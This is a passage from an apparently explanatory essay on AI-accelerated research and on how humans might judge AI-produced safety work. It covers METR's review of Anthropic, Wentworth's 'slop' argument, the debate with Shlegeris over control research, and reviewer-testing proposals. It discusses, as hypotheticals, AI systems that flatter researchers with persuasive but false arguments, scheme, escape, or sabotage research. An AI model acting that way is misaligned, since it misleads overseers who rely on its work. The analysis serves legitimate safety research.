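Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. The week METR published its findings, Anthropic also said in a securities filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concluded from METR's assessment and the company's policy that Anthropic had already met it.

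Experts outside the company had also misjudged the pace. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the prominent forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz thinks they should have believed the companies' own warnings. Whoever was right, people who study the question full time disagreed so much that some of their estimates put the company above its threshold and others put it below.

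Outside review helped here, but readers can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, and said the redacted details could help other companies go faster. METR worked under tighter terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), when Anthropic's internal report was the only source and the company could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review, and the three reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

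### Safety research that only looks sound

If AI does more of the research, that will include research on safety. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks this is where things are most likely to go wrong. In his account, a company builds an AI about as capable as a human researcher and asks it how to align a far more powerful one. The AI produces work that looks fine at first glance, which he calls slop. Nobody can test the solution on the more powerful AI without building that AI, and the company's researchers have experience only with weaker systems. They accept the solution, build the next model and discover too late, if at all, that the solution was wrong. In one variant, the AI is sycophantic and supplies clever arguments that the team's favourite ideas will work.

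Wentworth criticizes research on control, which mostly tries to stop AI systems that deliberately work against their developers. In his story, the AI never tries to escape or deceive anyone on purpose. The harmful step is the researchers' decision to believe the AI's work, so there is no escape for a sandbox to contain or forbidden action for a monitor to flag.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of control research, called this a reasonable account of control's limitations, but he did not accept that control should get less than about a fifth of the effort in safety research. He thinks it is clearly worthwhile to prevent an early AI from escaping or from sabotaging research on a large scale, and he has never presented control as a complete plan. Months later Wentworth wrote that neither he nor Shlegeris had seriously argued against the other's main point. They disagree about how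 likely early AI systems are to scheme and how hard that would be to fix.

Both positions can be reasonable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Wentworth considers 2% to 20% a sensible estimate of the chance that an early AI schemes successfully. Suppose the chance is 10%, and that if this doesn't happen, there is a 50% chance that people accept a false solution for the more powerful AI. The chance of avoiding both is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%. Perfect control would raise it to 50%, and perfect judgment of the research would raise it to 90%. On these numbers, accepting a false solution, which is Wentworth's concern, is by far the larger problem. But research on control could still deserve a fifth of the effort if it can easily remove most of the smaller risk, and nobody knows how to get close to perfect judgment. The two problems are also connected, since even an excellent reviewer would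 struggle with research from an AI that was sabotaging it.

A more hopeful objection is that AI has now proved famous conjectures, so it may soon do equally good work on safety. But by Wentworth's argument, the same model could be brilliant at mathematics and produce slop on safety. In mathematics, a proof checker rejects bad work, so developers can train and select for correctness. Where people have to judge the work, they may end up selecting for what persuades them.

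### Training for tasks nobody can mark

One proposed remedy is to train agents on tasks that people can mark and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't. For example, Bowkis and colleagues describe training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it will then be good at designing new ones. If the existing tests mostly measure how models behave when they know they are being tested, the agent will learn to predict that behaviour, and its training will have the same flaw as the tests, even though the two skills seem closely related.

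A developer would also need a way to know whether the skill had carried over. In the chess experiment by Burns and colleagues, it carried over to somewhat harder puzzles but not to the hardest. A good theory of how training generalises would solve this, but researchers don't have one yet, so for now developers would need another method to check whether this remedy had worked.

### Splitting the judgment into smaller ones

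A panel that can't say whether a model is safe may still be able to answer narrower questions. In debate, for example, two AIs narrow a dispute until a person can settle what is left. In a safety assessment, though, the last question may be how far the results of an experiment on a small sabotaged model apply to a large ordinary one, and experts can disagree about that as much as about the original question. Splitting the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. That is plausible, but nobody has established it for this kind of research.

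The panel must then combine the answers. If a conclusion depends on ten independent judgments, and the panel gets each one right 95% of the time, it will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. If the answers are probabilities that depend on one another, as in the ten-study example, the panel must also estimate how they are related. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods of scalable oversight have no satisfactory way to do this.

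Safety engineers sometimes draw a network that shows which judgments depend on which. With such methods, the work of producing the final number may be more useful than the number itself. Two reviewers of DeepMind's safety case tried a formal method for weighing its evidence, and found that it made them examine the evidence from several angles but that the results weren't directly useful. A panel that writes down what each of ten studies assumes might well notice that they all assume the same thing, and could then commission an experiment to test it.

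Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check. The new studies' score would be how well another agent could predict the conclusions of the original research from them. This would reduce the amount people have to check and the number of correlations to work out. But an error that ran through all the original research would survive, because the new studies would score well by reproducing the original conclusions, including the wrong ones.

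### Testing reviewers on problems with known answers

The most practical proposal is to test how good the reviewers are. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts problems that an expert can mark, or using completed research projects whose results came out too late to be in an AI's training data. They also propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Developers could use any of these tests to compare ways of organising a review before relying on one.

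As with physicians, reviewers would have to catch 29 planted errors in a row to show a catch rate above 90%. If each error were in a separate safety case, and each review took four person-months, as DeepMind's did, the test would take nearly ten person-years. Planting several errors in one case would take less work, but a team that misunderstood the case might miss all of them, so they would provide less evidence than errors in separate cases.

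Even a rough catch rate would be useful, because an assessor could put it into the calculation. In the example of the ten studies, their shared assumption had a 10% chance of being false. Suppose a review team that catches 60% of such flaws, and never raises a false alarm, examines the studies and finds nothing. The chance that the assumption is false falls to 0.04/0.94, or 4.3%, and the risk that the model is unsafe falls from 5.1% to 2.2%. With a team that catches 90%, that risk falls to 0.6%. These figures hold only if real flaws are as easy to find as the planted ones. People can plant only errors they have thought of, and Bowkis and colleagues worry most about errors that no person would think of.
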